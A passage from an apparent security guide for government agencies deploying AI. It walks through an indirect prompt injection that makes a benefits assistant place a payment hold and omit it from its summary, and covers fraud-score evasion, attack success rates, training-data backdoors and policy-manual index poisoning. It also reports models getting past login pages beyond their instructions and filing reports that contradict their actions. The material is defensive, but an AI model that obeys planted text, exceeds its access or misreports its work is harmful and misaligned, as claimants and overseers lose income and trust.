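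The drafting aid's low availability rating is below the usual starting level for claims information. The officer can justify it because caseworkers can still open the original files and write the letters themselves, but that will stop being true if the agency cuts the staff who know how. Once the assistant controls payment holds, a failure could leave payments frozen. Stine and colleagues say eligibility decisions can generally tolerate reasonable delays, but they are less sure that benefit payments can, at least for people who cannot manage their own money. A moderate rating is enough if staff can release a hold in the case system, but the rating should be high if only the assistant can release it.

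The authentication rating rises with the integrity rating, because anyone who can pass for a caseworker or for the assistant itself could stop a claimant's income. The nonrepudiation rating rises less. A caseworker using the drafting aid approves each decision under her own name, so the evidence does not depend on the assistant. When the assistant places a hold, the agency may have to show a tribunal what prompted it. Failing to do so would be serious, but staff could still release the money without knowing who had asked for the hold.

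A manager may suggest lowering the second version's rating back to moderate by having a caseworker approve each hold. If the assistant still has a credential that can hold payments, the approval step is a safeguard, and safeguards do not lower the rating. But if the assistant can only add suggestions to a caseworker's queue, it cannot hold payments, and the officer can rate it as a system without that power.

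### California's three-part rating

California has built FIPS 199 into a form for generative AI, the California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (SIMM 5305-F, 2025). The California Department of General Services' *Security for GenAI* (2025) requires state bodies to complete the form for every generative AI system they buy or build, unless a specific exemption applies. The form also covers renewals, tools already in use, and free chatbots into which staff enter state data.

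The risk level is the highest of three ratings: the FIPS 199 level, the type of data and the use case. A system with a low FIPS 199 level and a moderate use case is still high risk if it processes confidential data. The California Department of Technology called the three ratings "system, data, and business process" in its February 2025 version and reworded them in the August version.

Personal data alone is enough for a high rating, so both versions of the benefits assistant would be rated high. Without this rule, an officer might mistakenly rate an assistant that summarises medical reports as low-risk, because the form's examples of low-risk uses include summarising tools. But the final level does not show that the power to hold payments made the system more dangerous. An officer in California should therefore also consider all three component ratings and the separate FIPS 199 answers.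 She should not equate the state's "high" with the federal one, since a federal agency could rate the drafting aid moderate.

The two schemes also treat human checking differently. In California, a system that supports decisions without using personal or confidential data can drop from moderate to low if a qualified expert verifies its output against the original source. This rewards agencies for checking, but the rating becomes wrong once the expert stops. The state is stricter about changes to a system. The California Department of Technology requires a new form whenever an agency turns on AI features that the old one did not describe, so the agency would have to file one when the assistant gained its new power.

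### Common mistakes

The easiest way to get a rating wrong is to copy it from the old system. Someone gives the assistant the case system's moderate rating because the assistant is "part of" that system. The copied rating doesn't account for the new index or for the assistant's ability to repeat one error across every case. A rating record older than the assistant is good evidence that the rating was copied.

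Another mistake is to rate the model without considering the data it can access. An agency may rate the harm from a loss of confidentiality as low because the supplier truthfully says that its model keeps no personal data, even though the assistant can open every case file.

Leaving out residents' losses is harder to spot, and an official form can encourage it. For confidentiality, the California form covers only the potential impact "to the organization", so an officer who answered literally could rate a leak of medical evidence by the embarrassment it would cause the agency. The officer can avoid this by justifying every rating once for the agency and once for residents, and using the higher of the two levels.

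Written reasons make all these mistakes easier to catch. In NIST's sample record for the power plant, each objective has a starting level, an adjusted level and a sentence explaining the change. For example, integrity goes from low to high because false data could lead to the wrong control action. The guide also suggests comparing the ratings with the agency's business impact analysis, which records how quickly managers need each system back after a failure. If they want the assistant running again within four hours and its availability rating is low, either the rating or the analysis is wrong.

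## Integrity of what the AI system does

Once the benefits assistant can put payments on hold, a false instruction can stop someone's income. A system that acts has integrity if it follows only instructions from its owner and from staff the owner has authorised, and if the people whose papers it processes cannot steer what it does or writes.

Those papers are supposed to affect the result. If a claimant's payslip shows a low income, the assistant should draft a larger award. The payslip may supply facts about her case but must not change the assistant's task. A forged payslip also produces a wrong award, but that is ordinary fraud, which the agency can catch by asking the employer.

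An officer should secure the integrity of what the AI system does before the other four objectives, because an attacker who can steer the assistant seldom needs another way in. The attacker can make it email him someone else's file, make it act under its own login so that the log records the assistant instead of the attacker, or keep it so busy that caseworkers cannot use it.

### From a letter to a payment hold

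Suppose a man wants to stop his former partner's disability payments. He has no login to the case system, but he has a claim of his own and knows her claim number. An indirect prompt injection could then work like this:

1. The man uploads a letter to his own claim. Most of it is about his rent, but he has written one passage for the software that will read it, presenting a hold on her case as a routine step.
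2. The case system turns the file into plain text for the model. Colour, size and position disappear, so a line in white type at the foot of the page now looks like any other line.
3. A caseworker asks the assistant to summarise the new evidence. The software puts together the agency's instructions, her request, a description of each tool and the text of the letter.
4. The model continues the text. It calls a tool by writing a short request in a set format, so it places a hold in the same way that it writes a sentence. If the planted passage makes such a request a likely continuation, the model writes one.
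5. The surrounding software receives a correctly formatted request from the assistant's account, which has permission to place holds, and carries it out.
6. The model writes the summary that the caseworker wanted. If the planted passage also asked for silence about the hold, the summary may leave it out.

The request passes all the ordinary checks at step 5 because the assistant is genuine, its credential is valid and the request is correctly formatted. The hold is wrong only because an outsider wanted it, and the software has no record of that.

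An attacker can also do harm when the AI system has no tools. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve it. A claimant could try the same trick to make a read-only drafting aid describe her evidence as complete when half of it is missing. A caseworker who relied on that summary would make the wrong decision.

### Why a filter is not a cure

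A parameterised query prevents SQL injection by defining the command before the user's text is added. If someone types a valid database command into the surname field, the database stores it as a surname, so the programmer does not have to foresee the attack.

A filter examines the letter before the model gets it and estimates whether it contains an injection, so whoever builds the filter has to foresee roughly what an injection will look like. David C warns especially against filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. Filtering is even harder for a benefits office, because honest letters are full of requests. "Please pay my rent straight to my landlord" is a stranger's instruction, but the assistant ought to report it to a caseworker. A filter strict enough to stop more of the attacker's letters will also stop some honest ones like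 this.

Developers also train models to prioritize the agency's instructions over anything in a document, and software can mark which part of the context is the document. These methods make an attack less likely to succeed but do not rule it out. David C advises buyers to distrust products that claim to "stop" prompt injection, and adds that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

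His argument against expecting a complete fix is convincing, but it does not show how often attacks succeed. If only one letter in ten million could fool the assistant, most agencies would reasonably accept the risk.

### Altered inputs to a fraud score

Researchers found a version of this problem in predictive models years before anyone connected a language model to a case system. A fraud-scoring model does not follow instructions, so an attacker cannot plant any, but a claimant can alter the inputs until the model classifies a false claim as legitimate. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples.

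Take an illustrative fraud model with three inputs. Let *a* be 1 if the claimant opened the bank account in the past three months and 0 otherwise. Let *s* be 1 if another live claim has the same address and 0 otherwise. Let *r* be the amount by which the claimed rent exceeds the local average, in hundreds of dollars. The model calculates

z = −2 + 1.5a + s + 0.5r

and converts z into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Claims that score above 0.5 go to an investigator.

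A fraudster claims for a flat he does not live in, with a new account, a shared address and a rent $200 above average. His z is −2 + 1.5 + 1 + 1 = 1.5, which gives a score of 0.82. If he waits until the account is more than three months old and claims $100 less in rent, z falls to −0.5 and the score to 0.38. The claim is still false, but it no longer goes to an investigator.

A real model has many more inputs, so the fraudster has more to adjust. If he has a copy of the model, he can calculate which small change lowers the score most, make that change and repeat. Otherwise, he can submit claims and note which ones get investigated.

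*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that variants of simple, known attacks have regularly broken published defences against adversarial examples. Adding a second model to detect altered inputs does not solve the problem, because an attacker can fool both models at once. Training on altered inputs has given real protection only when it kept searching for new alterations that fooled the model as it learned, and only against the kinds of alteration included in that search.

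A benefits agency has the advantage of choosing its inputs. An income figure from the tax authority is much harder to fake than a rent figure the claimant types in. The agency can also investigate a random sample of low-scoring claims. If it picks 2% of them, the chance of picking at least one of a gang's 200 false claims is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%. Because the sample is random, the gang cannot avoid it by adjusting its claims, although the investigator still has to recognise the fraud.

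### How often attacks succeed

Early tests of prompt injection used fixed lists of attack texts, which overstate the security of any model whose developer has prepared for them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, measured this effect in January 2025. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models, using AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, travel, chat and banking tasks. In the office tasks, the strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. Staff from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, and the best worked 81% of the time on tasks they had not used to develop it. The model is now out of date, but later tests have found the same gap in success rates between old and new attacks.

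Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences in October 2025. Ten were meant to stop prompt injection, and the other two were meant to stop users from getting harmful answers for themselves. Some of the defences reword the model's instructions, others retrain the model on known attacks or filter what goes in, and two run a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. The team's automated attacks repeatedly proposed attack texts, scored them and revised the best. Most of the defences' inventors had reported that attackers almost never succeeded, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

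One of the defences repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on task. Against this defence, AgentDojo's stock attacks succeeded about 1% of the time, but the new attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The new attacks often presented the attacker's action as something the user's task required, and repeating the request does nothing to prevent that. The attacks also got past three of the four filters more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time.

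The conditions favoured the attackers, who had plenty of computing power and could see each filter's confidence score after every attempt. The man writing to the benefits office would see only whether his former partner's payments stopped. But only one of the four filters was proprietary, so someone like him could practise on his own copies of the other three.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public competition in which 464 people attempted about 272,000 attacks on 13 models. In most scenarios, they had to make an agent take a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of its final answer, as in step 6 above. They succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant. The competitors knew the exact action they had to cause and could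 see the conversation so far, which real attackers seldom can.

A low success rate per attempt can still mean many broken scenarios. Competitors beat Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted, or 35%. This share matters more to the benefits agency than the rate per attempt, because one man can send many letters. He can also practise on other models. Dziemian and colleagues took the attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where the attacks worked 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model.

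Newer models do better on tests of this kind. The Decoder, citing the system card (the document in which a developer publishes a model's test results), reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5's browser agent failed in all 129 scenarios. In a separate test by Gray Swan, the security firm that hosts the competition, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Gray Swan has continued the competition, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from it succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

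That last figure comes from *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). The Google DeepMind team did not take it as proof that the problem was solved, and built a stronger attacker from 16 AI agents that test attack texts, compare scores and leave each other notes. The agents share 320 tries at each of 100 scenarios. In one, the target model is booking a tutor, and the attack succeeds if the model records someone's blood pressure and heart rate with the exact figures the attackers chose. The table gives the number of scenarios in which the strongest attacker, built on Gemini 4 Argon, succeeded at least once.

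| Model under attack | Attacker won within 150 tries | Attacker won within 320 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66 | 90 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69 | 94 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97 | 99 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 | 99 |
| GLM-5.3 | 99 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99 | 99 |

The Gemini models faced these attacks without the filters that Google normally puts around them. The attackers' goals were also harmless, so a model could not refuse on the grounds that an action looked dangerous. This makes the test harsher than most, but it fits a benefits office fairly well, because a payment hold is a routine action and a request for one would not look malicious.

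The attacker's ability made a large difference. Older Gemini Flash models, used as attackers, beat Gemini 4 Argon in almost no scenarios. Attackers also did better when they kept a record of what had worked in earlier scenarios, which raised the Argon agents' wins against Gemini 3.8 Flash within 150 tries from 65 to 95. An agency that tests its assistant this year learns how it holds up against this year's attackers, but next year's attackers will have better models and longer records of what works.

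### What each defence guarantees and what it costs

A model that its developer has trained to resist injection may cost the agency nothing extra, but someone has to check the injection results before choosing it. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, which covers the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, reports that more capable models were not consistently more resistant. The choice is hardest for an agency that wants to run a downloadable model on its own computers to keep claimants' data in-house. Attacks succeeded against the three downloadable models in the table (Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek) in nearly every scenario, so protecting confidentiality this way could weaken integrity.

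A filter adds some delay and wrongly stops some honest letters. VentureBeat reported figures from February 2026 that give a rough idea of how much added safeguards help. When Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, the attackers' success rate by the 200th attempt was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts without safeguards, so the setting in which an assistant works can matter more than the filter around it. Neither training nor filtering guarantees protection, but Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, who probably make up most of the people trying to trick a benefits office.

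Human approval guarantees that a person agrees to each action before it takes effect. This protects claimants only if the person can tell a bad request from a good one. Dziemian and colleagues warn that a hijacked agent may invent a plausible explanation for what it did, and that the full logs are too long for people to inspect properly. The approval screen should therefore show the action itself, for example the claimant's name, the old account number and the new one. The ordinary case software should produce this screen, because an attacker may control what the assistant writes.

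Approval also takes staff time, and it becomes less useful as staff tire of it. Suppose the assistant proposes 200 actions a day and a proper check takes three minutes. Checking them all would take ten hours, so the caseworker will skim. After some weeks in which every request was fine, she may stop reading them. If the agency requires approval only for payment holds and bank account changes, say ten a day, the checks take half an hour and she has a fair chance of doing them well. Managers can check this by adding a few harmless test requests that she should refuse and counting how many she approves.

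Some designs give untrusted text no control over tools. They most closely resemble the fix for SQL injection, because they set the command before the data arrives. David C singles out an early one, CaMeL, from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025). It uses two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program of the steps needed. The other reads the untrusted documents and fills in the values the program needs, but it has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks the agency's rules before every tool call.

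Suppose a caseworker asks the assistant to compare a payslip with the income a claimant declared and to correct the record. The program opens the payslip, extracts the monthly pay, compares the two figures and writes the correct one into that claimant's income field. If the payslip contains a planted request to put another case on hold, the request has no effect because the program has no step that places a hold. The agency could also require a caseworker's approval before an account number from an uploaded document reaches the payment system.

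This guarantee holds however clever the planted text is, which neither training nor a filter can offer. But it covers only actions, so a planted passage can still make the reading model return a wrong income or a misleading summary. Someone also has to write the rules and keep them up to date, and a careless rule will let a harmful action through. The design also reduces the number of tasks completed. On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without protection, so the agency would lose about one in twelve of the tasks an unprotected agent can do. CaMeL struggles most when the next step depends on what a document contains, as when a caseworker tells the assistant to do whatever the letter asks.

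A benefits office would probably lose less than this, because much of its work already follows written procedures. It also may not need all of CaMeL. In a simpler version, a model with no tools reads each letter and fills in a form that accepts only dates, amounts and choices from a fixed list. Conventional software then processes the form. An attacker can still get a false amount into the form, but so can anyone with a forged payslip, and the agency already has ways to check for those.

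For the benefits assistant, separation is justified wherever the assistant can change a case or send something out. Holds and bank account changes should also need a caseworker's approval, since a wrong value can do serious harm even when the assistant follows the right steps. A filter is easy to add, but an agency should not rely on it alone because a capable attacker could get past it.

### When nobody is attacking

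An agent can also exceed its owner's instructions with no outsider involved. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a test in which Anthropic gave its models tasks on a computer screen, blocked them with a login page and supplied no password. Every Claude model the company had released tried to obtain a login in every run. In about 20% of runs, Mythos 5.1 went on to try more serious ways around the login page.

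Anthropic traced the habit to its own training. A few practice tasks had accidentally shown a login page without providing a password, and the models were rewarded for getting past it. When the company audited its computer-use tasks, it found that about half encouraged such shortcuts or left them open, and it withdrew those tasks until it could improve them. An outside tester found that Fable 5.1 had used a compiler (a program that turns code into runnable software) to read files it should not have reached. Anthropic rated this incident low severity because the model hid nothing and changed nothing outside the test. The company concluded that models will use every tool they can reach unless they are told the limits.

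A benefits assistant instructed to finish a case might look for another way into a record it cannot open. A filter on incoming letters would not catch this, because the letters are harmless. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that an agent may misunderstand an ambiguous task. Restricting the agent to a fixed sequence of steps prevents much of this behavior, as does withholding any credential the task does not need.

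The assistant's own report is not enough to show what happened. Anthropic found that in 0.18% of runs on one set of training tasks, Mythos 5.1's final report clearly contradicted what the model had done. Nobody has shown that this rate carries over to office work, but if it did, an agency that handled 10,000 cases a month would receive about 18 false reports each month. Staff should check what the assistant did in the case system's own records, which the assistant should not be able to edit.

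## Integrity of data, models and suppliers

Keeping a stranger's letter away from the assistant's tools gives little protection if the model came with a built-in fault or the policy manual contains a page that the policy team never wrote. The agency must therefore be able to show where its data, model files and AI software came from, and that nobody has altered them without authority.

Protecting integrity is difficult because the benefits agency built little of the assistant itself. A developer trained the model largely on text from the public web, volunteers wrote much of the software that runs it, and dozens of staff can edit the manual. An attacker can target any of these without sending the agency a letter.

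### Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

An attacker can poison a model's training by putting text where the developer will collect it as training data. If the text made the model worse at everything, testers would notice. A backdoor, which changes the model's behavior only when the input contains a certain trigger, is harder to find because testers don't know which trigger to try.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model means an impractical amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250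 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with some ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned this pattern would write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

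The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular job. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. Suppose an agency wants to fine-tune a model on 100,000 of its old letters, and 250 of them are poisoned. A reviewer who reads 500 at random has about a 71% chance (1 − 0.9975^500) of picking at least one poisoned letter, and may not see anything wrong with it.

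Gibberish would be of little use to an attacker, however, because caseworkers would notice it at once and it would not stop anyone's payment. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that switched the model from English to German slowly faded with further training on clean data. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also says an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training data, not writing enough of them.

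*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, by Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), estimates how hard it is to poison training data by posting comments on other people's websites. About 3.4% of the web pages they sampled had comments. The team planted comments in saved copies of web pages, and the software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9% of them. Of those, 5.5% got through the filters that developers use to remove poor text. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 documents in the training data would have to try about 190,000 pages. A program that posts comments automatically could post that many. However, the estimate rests on a single set of filters, and the team posted nothing on live sites.

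The same team then trained models on comments that favoured one company over its rival. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, the comments raised the preference for that company by 11 to 19 percentage points. After ordinary instruction training, only 2 to 3 points of the increase remained.

In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues reported a more worrying result in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned the web text used to train models of up to 4 billion weights, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands on a computer. The most effective poisoned documents read like ordinary technical notes and stated as fact that a certain kind of file path calls for a certain command, which downloads and runs the attacker's program. The largest model issued the command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of requests containing such a path.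 It almost never did so for other requests, and the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests.

The two teams found opposite effects of model size. Planted opinions faded more in larger models, but the planted command worked better in them: its success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest. The reason may be that an opinion and a fixed rule like the command survive later training differently. Nobody has run either experiment on a model as large as the ones agencies buy.

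Combining the most alarming number from each study would also be wrong. Hu and colleagues got their 92.7% by poisoning 0.1% of the training text, or about 500,000 documents. When they planted 2,500 documents with a different, rarer trigger, the agent issued the command for only 1.4% of requests, in a single training run. The 250-document figure comes from an attack that made models produce gibberish, and no study has shown that 250 web pages can make an assistant stop somebody's benefits.

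An agency that buys a well-known model is much more likely to be attacked with a forged letter than through a planted backdoor. But testing can't rule out a backdoor, because the agency doesn't know what input would trigger it. Hu and colleagues think limiting and checking an agent's actions is more practical than trying to guarantee clean data. For example, a backdoored model can't place a hold on a payment if it has no tool for doing so.

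### A false page in the policy manual

Poisoning a retrieval index is much easier than poisoning training data, because the attacker needs no access to training and the false text takes effect as soon as the system indexes it. The retrieval software turns each passage, and a caseworker's question, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then adds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, often the top five, to the model's context. A false passage has to be close enough to the question to be among those selected, and convincing enough for the model to base its answer on it rather than on the genuine passages.

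*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses one planted text per question. The attacker cannot see the other documents, the retrieval software's settings or the model. The planted text repeats the question, so that it is a close match, and then presents the true answer as out of date. There is often little genuine support for the true answer. When the team checked 50 ordinary questions, most had fewer than three relevant passages in the top five.

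Suppose the benefits agency's manual gives claimants 30 days to report a change in their rent. Someone then adds a page stating that the limit is now 7 days and that the old rule no longer applies.

1. The indexing software collects new pages from a shared folder every night. It picks up the false page because anyone who can save to the folder can publish to the assistant.
2. A caseworker asks the assistant to draft a reply to a claimant who reported her new rent after 12 days. The software retrieves both the true page and the false one.
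3. The model reads two rules, one of which says it has replaced the other. It follows the newer one and drafts a refusal to backdate the increase.
4. The caseworker checks the draft against the page it cites. The page says 7 days, so she signs.

The false page contains no instruction to the assistant, so a filter for prompt injection won't detect it. It can also affect more people than a single letter can. If the office sends 400 such replies a week and the page stays up for three weeks, 1,200 claimants may get a decision based on a rule that does not exist, and deleting the page won't correct those decisions.

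Vendors also sell filters to catch poisoned passages, but published test results make these filters look better than they are. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) point out that a widely used set of attack code puts the target question, word for word, at the start of every poisoned passage, which a filter can learn to spot. At least 8 of the 21 published evaluations they surveyed used poison built this way. They rebuilt one of the better filters, and it missed 19% of the poisoned passages. When they deleted the repeated question and changed nothing else, it missed 76%, and the retrieval software still found 93% of the poisoned passages. In 12 of the 21 evaluations, the developers did not report how many legitimate documents the filter would block in use. A buyer should ask how much poison a filter misses when the question is not repeated, and how many legitimate documents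 it blocks.

Controlling who can write to the index works better. The assistant should take rules only from pages that the policy team has approved in its own publishing system, and should keep them in a separate index from the case files. Otherwise it could mistake a claimant's description of the 7-day rule in her letter for policy. Each passage should carry its page number, version and approver, and the system should record which passages it used for each draft. If someone then finds a false page, the agency can list the letters that relied on it and reopen those cases.

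The agency can also ask the assistant the same 50 policy questions every night and compare the answers with the previous night's. If the answer for the time limit on reporting a rent change drops from 30 days to 7 and the policy team has not published a change, somebody should find out why before the office opens.

### Model files and workflow software

Some model files contain instructions as well as weights. Pickle, an older format common in Python, stores instructions for rebuilding the model, and the computer follows them as it loads the file. Whoever made the file can add other instructions, which run with all the server's permissions. Testing the model's answers does not prevent the harm, because the added instructions run before the model can answer anything.

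An agency should require a newer format such as safetensors, which holds only the model's numbers and a short description of how they fit together. If a supplier offers only the old format, staff can convert the file on a machine with no network connection and no credentials. They should also check whether the model needs extra code from its publisher, because some loading software will download and run that code if a setting allows it.

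Tools for building and running AI systems also have ordinary software flaws. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. In May 2025 it added one in Langflow, a program for building AI workflows by connecting boxes on a screen, and gave federal civilian agencies a deadline for fixing it. Anyone who could reach a Langflow server could, without logging in, run their own code through the feature that checked users' code. A workflow tool often holds the credentials for the model, databases and email account it connects, so an intruder there may not need to attack anything else.

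### The LiteLLM and European Commission thefts

LiteLLM is a free program that lets other software call many companies' models in the same way. Organisations usually install it 15 to 20 million times a week from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public library of software. LiteLLM needs keys to the many services it calls, which makes it a good target for attackers who want to steal them.

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI. They had probably stolen the credential they needed through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used. Attackers had compromised Trivy a few days earlier. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the attackers bypassed the project's normal release process and did not change its public source code. The malicious versions searched each computer for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, encrypted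 what they found and sent it to a web address that looked like LiteLLM's own.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) records more than 119,000 downloads. A user first reported the files 1 hour 19 minutes after they appeared, and PyPI's staff blocked them after 2 hours 32 minutes. According to LiteLLM's notice, the files were live for "about 40 minutes". A security officer who trusted that figure might have cleared an infected machine. LiteLLM was more cautious in its advice, telling anyone who had installed the program before 16:00 UTC that day to check.

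PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations took the newest version available. Installations that specified an older version did not get the false ones. People who used LiteLLM's official ready-made package were also safe, because it specifies an exact version of every part.

A public body had already lost data through the same scanner. The European Commission was running a compromised version of Trivy, and on 19 March the attackers obtained a key to its Amazon cloud account. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, reports that they used it to attach a new key to an existing user, which would be harder to notice than a new account. The Commission's security team detected the breach on 24 March, five days after the attackers got in, according to Help Net Security's *Trivy supply chain attack enabled European Commission cloud breach* (2026). Paganini (2026) reports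 in *European Commission breach exposed data of 30 EU entities, CERT-EU says* that the breach exposed data from at least 30 EU bodies, though the Commission's websites stayed up.

The Commission's breach and the LiteLLM attack both began with a security tool that had access to valuable keys. The breach did not involve AI, and the attack did not exploit anything specific to AI. An agency that buys a scanner for its AI software should also add the scanner to the inventory and give it only the access it needs.

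### Checks before and after a change

The agency should first decide who may supply which models and packages. Staff should get them only from these approved sources, preferably through an internal copy of the public library. They should also record who publishes each item, since a familiar product name is weak evidence of who published it.

The next check is on the file's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents that changes completely if a single character changes. PyPI advises developers to keep a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package, so that the installer rejects anything else. This would have kept out the false LiteLLM if the agency had made its list before the attack. Someone who updated the list that morning would have recorded the false version's hash as the correct one.

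A supplier can add a digital signature by signing a file's hash with a secret key, and the agency checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that nobody has changed the file since it was signed and, unlike a hash alone, that it came from someone who held the secret key. For a model made of many files, the supplier can list all their hashes and sign the list. LiteLLM has signed its ready-made packages since the attack.

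The signature does not prove that the developer trained the model honestly, or even knew what was in the training data. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, an outsider poisoned the web text, and the developer otherwise trained the model properly. Such a developer would sign the backdoored model in good faith, and the signature would be valid. A thief who stole the signing key could also produce a valid signature.

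The agency's inventory should also include indirect dependencies, which are packages that other packages require. Some organisations that had never chosen LiteLLM received the false version because an agent framework they had installed depended on it. An officer who hears about such an attack needs to know within an hour whether the agency has the affected version.

The agency should then wait before installing a new version. PyPI gives three days as an example, which would have been ample for an attack that lasted under three hours. The agency also needs a way to install urgent security fixes sooner, or it will leave known holes open. After the wait, it can try the new version on a separate test system with invented claimants and no live keys, then give it to a few caseworkers before everyone else.

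Before each wider release, staff should run the same closed cases through the old and new versions. If the two disagree on 12 of 500 cases, for example, a caseworker can read those 12 in an afternoon. This comparison catches careless changes and crude tampering, but not a hidden trigger that is absent from the test cases. An agency using a hosted model has no file to hash, so it should also run the comparison on a schedule and ask the supplier for a fixed version and notice of any change.

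Finally, the agency should check that it can restore the previous version of its system. It should keep the previous model, index, instructions, settings and packages together as one set, because an old model may not work properly with a new index. Staff should practise restoring the set before they need it. Restoring an earlier version does not undo a theft, so anyone who had installed the false LiteLLM package had to replace every password and key on the machine.

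In a January 2026 draft outline of AI controls for predictive models, NIST (2026) says it may include software integrity, provenance, component authenticity, change control and separate test environments. An agency can start using these controls before the text is final.

### What the federal government asks of suppliers

For a few years, US agencies had to get software producers to sign an attestation that they followed secure development practices. The Office of Management and Budget withdrew that requirement on 23 January 2026 in memorandum M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026). Each agency must now set its own requirements based on its own risk assessment. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of software and hardware. They may still use the old attestation form, and may require suppliers to provide, on request, a software bill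 of materials, which lists a product's components.

Vought argues that the old rules were "unproven and burdensome", rewarded paperwork over real security and ignored insecure hardware. The LiteLLM case gives him some support, because a developer could have described its release process truthfully on a form and the attackers would still have bypassed that process. With a single form, developers also answer the same questions about a program that prints leaflets as about an agent that can stop payments.

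The opposing argument is mostly about who will do the work. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda*, a law firm's note to clients, notes that suppliers can no longer rely on one federal standard and will have to follow each agency's requirements. A supplier could have to answer twenty different questionnaires. A large department can write a good questionnaire and insist on answers, but a small benefits agency may lack both the staff to write one and the buying power to make a big AI company reply. Under the old rule, the small agency at least got the same signed statement as every other agency.

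OMB is right that a form is poor evidence of security, but it was easy to obtain, and a small agency has little to replace it with. The benefits agency should therefore keep asking for the form and the list of components. For a cloud service, OMB advises that the list cover the software that is running, which may differ from what the supplier shipped.

Neither document was designed to describe a model's training. The agency should therefore add four terms to the contract: the exact model version, the sources of any data used to fine-tune it for the agency, notice before the model changes, and the right to run the agency's comparison tests before the change takes effect. If a supplier refuses all four, the agency would have to take the model on trust, and the officer should record this in the risk assessment.

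## Confidentiality of what the system holds and reads

A genuine model from an honest supplier can still show a claimant's medical report to the wrong person. Confidentiality requires that information reach only the people entitled to it, wherever the system keeps it. In an office without AI, the report stays mostly in the case file, and the case system controls who may open it. Once the benefits assistant has used the report, parts of it may also be in a prompt, the retrieval index, the assistant's notes and the logs. If the agency trains a model on its case files, parts may be in the weights too. The case system's access rules do not cover these copies unless someone extends them.

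### Staff who paste documents into outside services

The simplest leaks happen without an attacker. On 27 January 2026, Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director of CISA, had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT in summer 2025. According to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*, none of the documents were classified, but they were marked "for official use only". The uploads set off internal security alerts and led to a review by the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department.

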